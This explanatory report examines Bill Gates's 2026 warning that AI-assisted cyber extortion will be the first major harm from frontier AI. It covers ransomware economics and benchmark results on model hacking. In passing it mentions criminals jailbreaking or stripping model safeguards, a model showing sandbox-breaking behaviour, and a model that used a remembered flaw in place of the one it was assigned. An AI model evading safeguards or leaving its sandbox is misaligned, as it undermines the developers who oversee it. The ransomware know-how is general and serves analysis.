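# Bill Gates's warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks and extortion will be the first major harm from frontier AI

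## What Gates said, and the terms needed to judge it

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, spent much of 2026 warning governments about artificial intelligence. His worries include vanishing jobs, engineered pandemics and the effect of AI on children. On October 11, 2026, he told a television interviewer that he expected cyberattacks to be the danger people would see most dramatically over the next year. He had in mind criminals who break into computer systems with the help of very capable AI models that no longer have their developers' protections. These criminals might extort money from the victim or profit when the disruption moves a market.

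Gangs were locking the files of hospitals, councils and manufacturers, and charging for the key, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Such attacks were expected to continue anyway, so Gates's forecast is about what changes once capable AI reaches the people already carrying them out. Judging it depends heavily on his exact words.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model in January may be ordinary by December. *Safeguards* are the protections developers put around such a model, which include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model answers, checking who holds an account, and watching for patterns of misuse. Most safeguards run on the developer's own servers, so they don't cover private copies of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how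 the model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Someone who runs a private copy has no account for the developer to close, and can also alter the model's refusal training. News reports often call these models "open-source", a looser term for much the same thing.

### From "manageable" to "the world's top priority"

Gates was already worried about criminals early in the current AI boom. In May 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as "scared" of the technology falling into the wrong hands. At the time, he treated this danger as a reason not to pause research, because "bad guys" would not observe a pause.

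Two months later he published an essay titled *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. Fortune (2023) read it as a dismissal of fears that AI could destroy humanity. Gates likened language models to cars and nuclear weapons, which had also frightened the public when they were new. Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*, recalls that Gates also thought at the time that AI's disruptions would resemble those of the personal computer or the internet, and that society would adapt.

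By January 2026, Gates's public concern about AI misuse centred on biology. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, reported that Gates feared an attack on the scale of the COVID pandemic if AI reached the wrong people.

The larger change of tone came on August 26, 2026, when Gates published *The turbulent AI era is here* on his personal website. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reported that the essay was nearly 6,000 words long and that its proposed remedies included new taxes and bans. It also quoted his view that addressing the risks should be "the world's top priority". Gates wrote that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice". Axios' *AI+* (2026) summarized his complaint as being that the technology was advancing faster than governments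 and society were preparing for it.

Crime was part of the August warning but not its main focus. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists "emboldened criminals" alongside stunted child development and vanishing jobs for the young. In an accompanying New York Times interview, Gates gave pathogens as his example of extreme risk. He said a few people with access to advanced AI might be enough to develop new ones, and he wanted international agreements to monitor and restrict such work. The Nightly's *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit* also quotes his response to the voluntary measures that the White House and the industry preferred: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he asked. "No, thanks!"

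Gates gave more interviews in September and used stronger language. "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving," he said in CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*. Later that month he warned that AI could cause catastrophes with "a billion deaths". *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'* (Knox, 2026) reported that he also attacked a "full speed ahead" approach to development.

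On September 29, Gates told Ezra Klein, the New York Times podcast host, that "we crossed the cyber threshold" and the biological one "early this year". *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) gives Gates's reasons. He said that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, but small groups with the latest AI tools could now do it. He also pointed to models that find security bugs in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years, and named the releases leading up to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

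That cyber evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gates drew. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses it. A model that finds a flaw people missed for two decades has shown real skill at finding vulnerabilities, and the same skill lets the software's maker repair the flaw. To carry out the crippling attack Gates had in mind, an attacker must also write a reliable exploit, find a victim who still runs the flawed version, and do much more work once inside the victim's system.

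In the same conversation, Gates complained that Anthropic had set the filters too high on its Mythos and Fable models, so that people asking about cancer ended up with a smaller model. He objected to leaving that decision to companies, and to how easily anyone can take an open model and switch off the monitoring.

Gates has spent his working life in software, and in 2002 he wrote the memo that made security a company-wide priority at Microsoft, but he does not study cybercrime. He also has ties to the industry he criticises. Fortune noted in 2023 that he had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it. The campaign has also faced questions about Jeffrey Epstein, judging by an Axios piece that GeekWire listed as further reading. Gates's standing therefore lends little support to his forecast, which needs evidence of its own.

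### The October 11 interview

Most of the headlines came from Gates's statement that cyberattacks were the front "that we'll probably see most dramatically in the next year", quoted in The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026). He contrasted this with the danger that dominates much writing on AI risk, in which a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. "The real danger right now is not the AI's getting out of control," he said. He wanted people to work on that problem, but he put it "years away in terms of the big impact that might have".

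Gates saw "bad people using AI" as the nearer danger. He said trouble comes "when you have bad people, no safeguards, and then the latest models". That combination would produce "a lot of negative surprises" over the next year, which he expected "primarily in the cyber area". He complained that "right now, you're allowed to take all those safeguards out", and again rejected President Trump's position that self-regulation by the companies was enough.

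Other accounts of the same day add the financial motive. Antipov (2026), in *Билл Гейтс считает вымогательство с помощью ИИ более близкой угрозой* ("Bill Gates considers AI-assisted extortion a nearer threat"), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, paraphrased Gates as saying that criminals have long had a clear way to make money, by threatening a victim with damage and demanding payment, and that AI can strengthen such operations. By Antipov's account, Gates also mentioned disrupting systems to profit from movements in the stock market or in *stavki*, a Russian word that can mean either bets or interest rates. Womack (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds alarm on AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Fox News report, also says he warned of extortion schemes and disrupted financial systems. Both reports paraphrase the extortion and market parts of the forecast, while the parts about timing and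 safeguards are quoted.

The accounts differ on which network interviewed Gates. The Express Tribune and Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns of surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* both credit ABC News, but they are so similar that they probably come from one wire story and should count as one source. Antipov credits CNN. There may have been only one interview, with one account naming the wrong network. Womack's report is some evidence for this, since it combines the phrase "negative surprises", which the wire copy attributes to ABC, with the extortion and financial disruption that Antipov attributes to CNN. But well-known guests often appear on several programmes on a Sunday morning, and Womack could have drawn on two of them. The quoted sentences more likely come from ABC, because the wire copy names only ABC alongside the direct speech. The remarks on extortion and markets may come from CNN.

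### December, and what the forecast commits Gates to

On December 3 Gates spoke at a conference in San Francisco run by the news site Axios. He said he "would be stunned" by any week in the next several years without "a significant cyber event that makes the news". This forecast is bolder than October's because it covers every week for several years, but weaker because, as worded, it does not require AI to have played any part in the events. Bragg also reports that Gates expects societies to rely on AI to watch for cyber threats and to protect power grids and financial systems, and so thinks the idea of an "off switch" for AI is a misconception. Switching the systems off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's own defences. Gates hoped that a run of incidents would get the United States to "wake up".

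In the same days, Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which asks members of the incoming Congress to treat AI as their top priority and proposes seven steps for them to begin in January. In the letter, he also rejects the analogy that AI will change society as personal computers and the internet did, calling it "totally misleading", though he had made a similar argument in his 2023 essay.

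Together, Gates's statements support a more modest claim than "cybercrime will be the first major harm from frontier AI". That phrase is an interpretation that adds to what he said in a couple of places.

Gates's forecast was about which harm people would *see* most dramatically, so it could come true even if a quieter harm is larger or began earlier. A week-long outage at a payments company, for example, would get more news coverage than a slow fall in graduate hiring, even if the fall in hiring eventually cost more people more money. He also said "probably" and gave a period ending in October 2027. Less than two months of that period had passed when he spoke in San Francisco.

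Gates is also ranking the harms by how soon they will come, not by how severe they are. In the October interview he asked for tighter restrictions against both bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and two weeks earlier he had told Klein that AI had crossed both thresholds. He talks about a billion deaths, so he does not think extortion is the worst thing AI could do. He seems to think that both dangers are already possible and that crime will come sooner.

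Finally, Gates could be right about the attacks but wrong about their cause. He expects the surprises to come from criminals who run the latest models without safeguards. A terrible series of attacks in 2027 might instead come from government hackers, or from criminals who lied their way past the safeguards of an ordinary commercial model. That would support his prediction about cyberattacks, but would give much less support to his diagnosis and to the case for controlling open models that he builds on it.

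### How an extortion attack runs

Suppose a gang targets a regional group of hospitals and needs a way in. It might trick an employee into typing a password into a fake staff login page, buy a working password from another criminal who collects them, or use a vulnerability in a system that faces the internet. When a vulnerability becomes known, the software's maker issues a fix that every customer has to install, while attackers work on an exploit. The *time to exploit* is the interval between a vulnerability becoming known and its first use in an attack. If the hospitals install fixes once a month and this interval shrinks from two months to two days, they become much easier to break into even though they have changed nothing.

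One computer is rarely worth much, so the gang uses it to look for accounts with wider permissions, patient records, the systems the wards depend on, and the backups. This stage can take hours or weeks, and it gives defenders their best chance, because an intruder exploring a network behaves differently from a nurse looking up a blood test.

Next the gang locks the victim's data or systems, steals data, or does both. *Ransomware* is software that locks a victim's data or systems so that the attacker can demand payment. A hospital with good backups, kept out of the intruder's reach, can restore its files and refuse to pay, so many gangs copy the data before they lock anything. *Data extortion* is a demand for payment under threat of publishing stolen data, with or without locking systems. Backups don't help against it, because the gang still has a copy of the data.

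Then the demand arrives, usually with a deadline and often with a sample of the stolen files as proof. Many victims bargain, and some hire professional negotiators. If the hospitals pay, they generally pay in cryptocurrency, which the gang must convert into spendable money without being traced by the police. In return, the gang promises to unlock the files and delete its copies, but the unlocking tool may work badly, and the victim has no way to check that the copies are gone.

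A single group rarely does all of this itself. Some criminals write ransomware and rent it out for a share of the takings, others sell access to networks they have already broken into, and others launder the proceeds. So even before any AI model was good at hacking, a would-be extortionist with little technical skill could buy most of what he lacked. This complicates the idea that AI gives unskilled people new abilities, because they could already buy part of what it offers.

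The form of AI the gang has also matters. A chatbot can write, in good Norwegian, the email that leads to the false login page. An *agent* is a model connected to tools and software that let it carry out a task over many steps. In principle, it could do the slow trial and error of the second stage in many networks at once. Whether the gang uses a chatbot or an agent, the hospital board still decides whether to pay.

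The market route in Gates's remarks does not depend on the board's decision. A *short position* is a trade that gains when the price of a security falls. An attacker who shorts a company's shares and then disables its systems does not need to demand or negotiate a ransom, because the money comes from whoever holds the other side of the trade. The attacker does need capital, a brokerage account, and a large enough fall in the share price.

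### What would count as harm from AI

Gates's September remark about thresholds concerns what models can do. Researchers can test that fairly directly, for instance on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. His October forecast concerns what criminals will do with the models. The evidence for it has to come from real cases, because a model's success on a range does not establish what criminals will do.

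Neither kind of evidence shows how much of the damage is due to AI. That depends on *uplift*, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can rerun last year's attacks without the models. It is also easy to confuse with how often criminals use AI. If a gang extorts ten companies one year by its old methods, then adopts a model, uses it in every attack, and extorts twelve the next year, the number of AI-enabled attacks rises from zero to twelve. The uplift is only two, assuming nothing else changed between the two years.

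## The economic argument for expecting criminal attacks first

Gates gave his interviewers a conclusion and some of his reasons. With the missing steps filled in, the argument has six premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. AI models can already do much of the work of breaking into a network and extorting its owner. Researchers can test this on cyber ranges, and by comparing people who have a model with people who don't.
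2. Extortion is a proven business, so criminals don't have to invent a way to make money from a break-in. Payment records and crime statistics show how good a business it is.
3. The crime needs no laboratory and no physical material. Case reports show what attackers had to obtain, and specialists can compare that with what a biological attack would take.
4. Criminals can get capable models without working safeguards. Testing this means measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and how much effort it takes to strip or evade a model's protections.
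5. Defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. The evidence here is how quickly organisations fix known flaws and how often they catch intruders.
6. The combined damage is large. Loss figures and records of interrupted services can show this, once someone has subtracted the damage that criminals would have done anyway.

The main argument for expecting criminal cyberattacks first is that they face no physical obstacles. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen still has to grow it, but an agent that can break into a network can do so from wherever it runs.

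All six premises could be true and crime might still change very little. If the work that models do never limited how many attacks gangs carried out, making it cheaper won't produce many more. Judging whether it would requires looking at what an attack costs and what it earns.

### What an attack has to earn

Suppose a gang is deciding whether to attack a particular company. A simple model of its return is

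expected profit = *p* × *q* × *R* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the gang gets into the network and does enough there to make a credible demand. The chance that the victim then pays is *q*, the ransom is *R*, and *C* is the cost of the attempt, which the gang bears whether or not it succeeds. The attack is worth making when *R* is larger than *C* divided by *p* × *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *q* is 25% and *C* is $20,000. One attempt in forty ends in a payment, so the gang needs a ransom of $800,000 to cover the cost of forty attempts and break even. Few small firms could pay that much. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $2,000 and changes nothing else, the break-even ransom falls to $80,000. A haulage firm or dental practice that was safe because attacking it was unprofitable is now a worthwhile target, and there are many firms like that.

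The values for *p* and *q* are invented, but they are close to published estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled a competent ransomware crew attacking a smaller firm without AI. They put its chance of success at 60% for getting in, 50% for running its code, 70% for gaining wider permissions, 65% for spreading to other machines and 80% for doing the final damage. The product is about 11%, though the full model's overall figure must be a little lower because it also includes some easier steps. They assumed that about 30% of victims pay. On these numbers, even a flawless AI could raise *p* only about ninefold, because *p* can't exceed 100%.

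Economists described ransomware in this way well before there was widespread concern about AI agents. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) treats each attack as a lottery ticket, which a gang will keep buying as long as the expected winnings exceed the price. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) separates the cost of each extra unit of attack effort from the fixed cost of developing the ransomware. A gang can spread that fixed cost over many victims, but only if the same tool works on all of them.

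In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), the closest published version of the economic argument, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue that attackers have usually had to choose between using one generic attack on millions of people and putting weeks of work into a single target, such as a bank. Gangs had little reason to bother with obscure software, because a program with 10,000 users takes less work to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Language models make tailoring an attack much less work, so a gang could look for easy flaws in thousands of minor products and adapt its demands to each victim.

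The models don't have to be reliable either. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model made something up, the gang loses only a tenth of its takings. In the example above, suppose AI cuts the cost to $2,000 but makes enough mistakes to halve the chance of entry. The break-even ransom is then $160,000, a fifth of the original figure.

AI might also raise *q* and *R*. As a stand-in for stolen data, the same researchers gave models the Enron archive, half a million emails from employees of the collapsed energy company. A model found about twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. Without human help, it also found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers acknowledged that some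 of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to keep falling. They also wrote, in May 2025, that models were worse than human experts at finding vulnerabilities, but that is out of date, given the bugs found by the models Gates described to Klein.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Germany's mid-sized companies. According to the paper, agents let attackers profitably target firms that "previously appeared too small to justify tailored operations". These firms often have no security staff on duty at night and no reliable routine for fixing flaws.

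The chance of entry, *p*, also depends on what the victim spends on defence. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models both sides' costs and predicts that AI will eventually strengthen defences, but more slowly than it strengthens attacks. If defenders instead get better tools as soon as the gangs do, *p* could fall fast enough to cancel much of the saving in *C*.

### A trade with many specialists

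The formula treats the gang as a single business, but specialists divide the work. The *operators* who write the ransomware rent it to *affiliates*, who carry out the attacks. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of the ransomware business, notes that affiliates may move freely from one group to another for a better commission. Many affiliates buy access to networks from *access brokers*.

Some of these services were already very cheap before AI could have made a difference. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) found that criminals could license password-stealing software for $125 to $200 a month and buy access to an infected machine for a median price of $5. A $5 machine rarely provides a way into a hospital's network, but at these prices AI can save criminals little money at the low end of the market.

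The best view of a large operation comes from LockBit, a group that leased its ransomware to affiliates around the world. Someone hacked it in May 2025 and published its management database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the leak and public Bitcoin transaction records to reconstruct how the business worked. The group kept about 20% of each ransom, and the affiliate apparently got the rest. Anyone with $777 could join a low-tier programme, and the database labelled 62 of its 75 users "newbie".

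Most of these newcomers can't have earned much. The leak covers a little over four months and contains 208 negotiation chats, and in many of them the victim never replied. The researchers found 19 payment addresses in the chats that had received any money, a total of 6.8 bitcoin, worth well under $1 million at the time. Police had seized LockBit's infrastructure in 2024, so affiliates of a group that hadn't been disrupted would probably have earned more. Still, these affiliates got professional ransomware, a payment system and a famous name to threaten people with for $777, and few of them made a profit.

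Older payment data also suggest that organisation matters. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) traced $95.7 million in ransoms to groups that ran ransomware as a service. The more numerous criminals who used simpler, off-the-shelf ransomware took $5.5 million. Part of the gap must come from the choice of victim, since the organised groups sometimes received very large single payments, including one of $11 million, though extorting a victim of that size also takes organisation.

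### Was skill ever the constraint?

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that technical skill matters only marginally in most cybercrime. It draws on an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and follows the discussion up to mid-2026. Novices got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already. They saved time looking up errors, but spent some of it checking the model's code.

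On this account, criminal businesses stay small because of dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the takings into usable money. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI agents to do this work. AI-assisted coding did spread quickly there from January 2026, but people kept announcing finished projects and then complaining that they couldn't make money from them. Some markets also became crowded. Romance scammers, for instance, reported losing victims to chatbots.

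One of their findings supports Gates's case. Safeguards seemed to slow people down by adding cost and effort. After 2024, forum users complained that it was hard to find a *jailbreak* (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) that lasted more than a week. If safeguards have been holding some criminals back, capable models without them should let those criminals do more.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, argues instead that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that frontier AI is removing that limit. The security experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed on much the same point. Some said that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was getting a group to accept you, and recalled that LockBit once asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others said that technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities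 and writing exploits, took up most of an affiliate's time and that AI could cut it drastically.

The two camps may be talking about different things. A newcomer can buy tools, so a lack of skill doesn't keep him out of the trade. But someone skilled still has to spend hours inside each victim's network deciding what to do next, because no script does that well. Those hours can limit how many networks an experienced affiliate gets through in a month. If so, AI will help established crews before it helps beginners, which fits what happened on the forums. Those forums are also least likely to reveal established crews. Hughes and colleagues say that open forums give no view of invitation-only groups or the larger gangs, which are the groups best placed to shut down a hospital.

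### The costs that AI leaves in place

AI can reduce the cost of an attempt without reducing several of the gang's other costs. One is the share that goes to other people. An affiliate who hands over 20% of each ransom needs a ransom 25% larger to break even, so the $80,000 in the example becomes $100,000. Another is laundering. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) subtracts the cost of handling the money from every payment, and a gang that collects more ransoms has more money to launder.

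Negotiation is a less clear case. LockBit's affiliates followed a rough script of an opening demand, a free test decryption, some haggling and then threats, and a chatbot could probably manage most of that. But the outcome depends largely on the victim. A firm with good backups, a policy against paying or a professional negotiator won't necessarily give in to better-written messages. LockBit's affiliates read their victims' insurance contracts and bank statements to work out what the victims could afford. AI could do that reading faster, but it wouldn't increase the amount a victim can pay. Several experts in the Murray study thought a larger demand might put a small company out of business.

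The risk of arrest also limits how far AI can lower a criminal's costs. If a criminal would want $10 million to compensate him for going to prison, and thinks each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, that risk costs him $10,000 per attempt, however cheap his software becomes. If it makes up half of his original $20,000 cost, and AI cuts the other half by 90%, his total cost falls only to $11,000. The risk is much smaller for a gang whose own government leaves it alone. When two Russian-speaking victims appeared in LockBit's chats, the administrator offered them free decryption and blamed an infiltrator, which suggests that the group wanted to avoid trouble at home.

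Finally, more attacks could lead fewer victims to pay. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) models a victim who doesn't know whether the criminal will restore the files after payment or never restore them. The victim has less reason to pay as the second kind of criminal becomes more likely. A wave of careless newcomers with AI tools could therefore make victims less willing to pay any attacker. Some of LockBit's victims were already complaining that the decryption tool didn't work.

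The table shows how much these things matter. All of the figures are illustrative, and *p* is 10% throughout.

| Situation | Cost of an attempt (*C*) | Chance of payment (*q*) | Break-even ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20,000 | 25% | $800,000 |
| AI cuts the whole cost by 90% | $2,000 | 25% | $80,000 |
| AI cuts half of the cost by 90% | $11,000 | 25% | $440,000 |
| AI cuts the whole cost by 90%, and fewer victims pay | $2,000 | 10% | $200,000 |
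| AI cuts half of the cost by 90%, and fewer victims pay | $11,000 | 10% | $1,100,000 |

In the last row, the gang is worse off than it was before AI. So the economic argument predicts a large increase in attacks on small firms if most of the cost of an attack is skilled work, the gang has little fear of the police, and victims keep paying at about the current rate. The first two conditions plausibly hold for an experienced crew in a country that tolerates it. Checking the third requires payment statistics.

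The gang's profit is also a poor guide to the harm it does. A hospital that refuses to pay still has to cancel operations and rebuild its systems. A fall in payments protects victims only once gangs stop attacking because of it, and a gang that has just acquired cheap tools may take a while to notice that it is losing money.

### A standard for "major" harm

Without a fixed standard, almost any bad week for computer security could seem to confirm Gates's forecast. A workable one has a test of size and a test of cause. On size, a harm is major if a single attack, or a connected series of attacks within twelve months, causes at least one of the following:

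- losses of $100 million or more
- ten or more deaths
- the loss of an essential service, such as hospital care, fuel, power or payments, for a day or more to at least 100,000 people

These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but past cases give some sense of scale. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service about £92 million (roughly $120 million) and led to the cancellation of 19,000 appointments. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites that cost from the UK health department. It also gives median costs from a 2019 study of insurance claims, which were $48,000 for an incident at a small or mid-sized business and $1 million for one at a large business. At those median costs, it would take about 2,100 small incidents or 100 large ones to reach $100 million. The true number is probably lower, since a few very expensive incidents pull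 the average well above the median. A connected series of small attacks can therefore meet the threshold, and it should, because the economic argument implies many small victims.

The test of cause, which counts damage only if it is due to uplift from AI, is harder to meet. For a single attack, there must be evidence that a model did work the crew lacked the people or the ability to do. Tidying up the grammar of a phishing email would not be enough. For a series of attacks, only the damage beyond what would have happened without AI counts. WannaCry and the ransomware campaign that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022 both pass the test of size but fail the test of cause. *Sovereign by necessity?* uses the Costa Rica campaign as an example of how much damage extortion can do to a small country.

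The test of cause will be hard to apply to crime as a whole. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count how many large financial firms suffer data breaches each year through AI-enabled attacks, and found no public source with complete data. Even a full count would show only how often attackers used AI, not how much it helped them. The most convincing evidence will therefore probably come from individual attacks that investigators have reconstructed in detail.

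## Controlled tests of models and of people using them

Controlled tests are the most direct evidence for the first premise of the economic argument, that models can already do much of the work of breaking into a network. In many of these tests, evaluators give a model tools and a target and record how far it gets on its own. Other tests compare people who have a model with people who don't, which comes closer to measuring uplift, meaning how much a model helps an attacker.

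The newest results came from two families of models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. By then, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos 5 followed in June and Mythos 5.2 in November.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes it as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

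Evaluators often run these tests with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, to learn what the underlying model could do. Ordinary customers get much less, because the public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with strict filters. When the filters flag a request as hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually handles it instead. The test scores therefore show what criminals could get only if they evaded the safeguards or had a copy without any. Open-weight models, which they could run without safeguards, trail the frontier by some months on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

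### Hacking puzzles

In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the evaluator hides a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. The model has to find the weakness, exploit it and retrieve the flag. Security professionals train and compete on the same kind of puzzle. Grading is easy because the submitted flag is either right or wrong.

AISI has 95 of these challenges at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored about the same, 71.4% according to The Decoder.

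AISI also uses short tasks of this kind to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Task lengths come from timing human experts on some tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

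Then the models became too capable for this method to measure. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write, so that it can compare old models with new ones. Within that limit, Mythos Preview still solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours each, on every attempt. The tests can't measure the horizon of a model that never fails the longest tasks. Six tasks are also weak evidence for a trend, and AISI had timed experts on them only a few times. OpenAI retired its own capture-the-flag set for a similar reason, because its models were scoring too close to the maximum.

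Puzzles make hacking look easier than it is. A puzzle's author has put a weakness in it, so a model always has something to find, but a criminal probing a real company's network can't be sure of that. A puzzle also tests only one or two skills in isolation, while the attack on the hospital group described earlier needs many skills used in the right order.

### Finding flaws in real software

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test uses 1,829 real vulnerabilities that other people have already found and published. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. Evaluators can check a model's answers against published flaws, but some of those flaws may have appeared in the model's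 training data.

Testing on unpublished flaws avoids that problem, but nobody knows how many there are to find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 in scans of the Firefox browser. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and spending more on a scan can also increase the number of flaws it finds.

That difficulty affects much of the evidence on finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached selected companies, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving those companies up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws, and older models might have found many of the same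 ones with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited internet software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

Mythos Preview may therefore have been only a little better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Those abilities save time for defenders with many reports to check, and would also save time for attackers.

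### Building exploits

The evidence of a jump is stronger for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains that the latest models reflect the long-term trend rather than a sudden jump. One of its examples is a roughly accurate forecast of scores on a general software engineering test. The Forum and those who see a sudden jump could both be right if coding ability improved steadily while the ability to build exploits improved faster. A slight improvement in coding may let a model finish exploits that it previously had to abandon near the end.

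Anthropic later said that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when it came out. Researchers soon supplied harder ones, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. In June, The Decoder reported scores of 40% for Opus 4.8, 69% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. By September, Astra had scored 100%.

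The last step may partly reflect the scoring, since OpenAI credits a model with everything it achieved across five attempts at each flaw. Memory may also have inflated the perfect score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws, results that memory can't explain.

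OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on two widely used products, a browser and an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had the source code and could run up to 64 agents at once. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours, but it helps only someone who can already run a program on the machine, so a gang would still need another way in.

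Attackers often lack a program's source code and have to work out what it does from its finished form, which is called *reverse engineering*. OpenAI tested this skill on 262 unpublished program files, to keep the models from relying on memory. Given four attempts at each file, Astra fully solved 99.2% of them and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra did less well on 22 challenges that involved breaking through software meant to contain or filter untrusted material. It succeeded in 10 and Sol in one. The software's makers had known about only one of the flaws in these challenges.

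Irregular, a security company, tested both models for OpenAI on a wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber set has 226 tasks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared routes to the goal. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. CyScenarioBench contains ten long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the success rates.

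| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Progress on the long attacks was especially fast. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 had scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench in June, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero. But evasion barely improved. A gang that needs days inside a hospital's network to find the backups has to go unnoticed, so a model that is excellent at breaking in but mediocre at hiding would be less useful to the gang than expected from its other scores.

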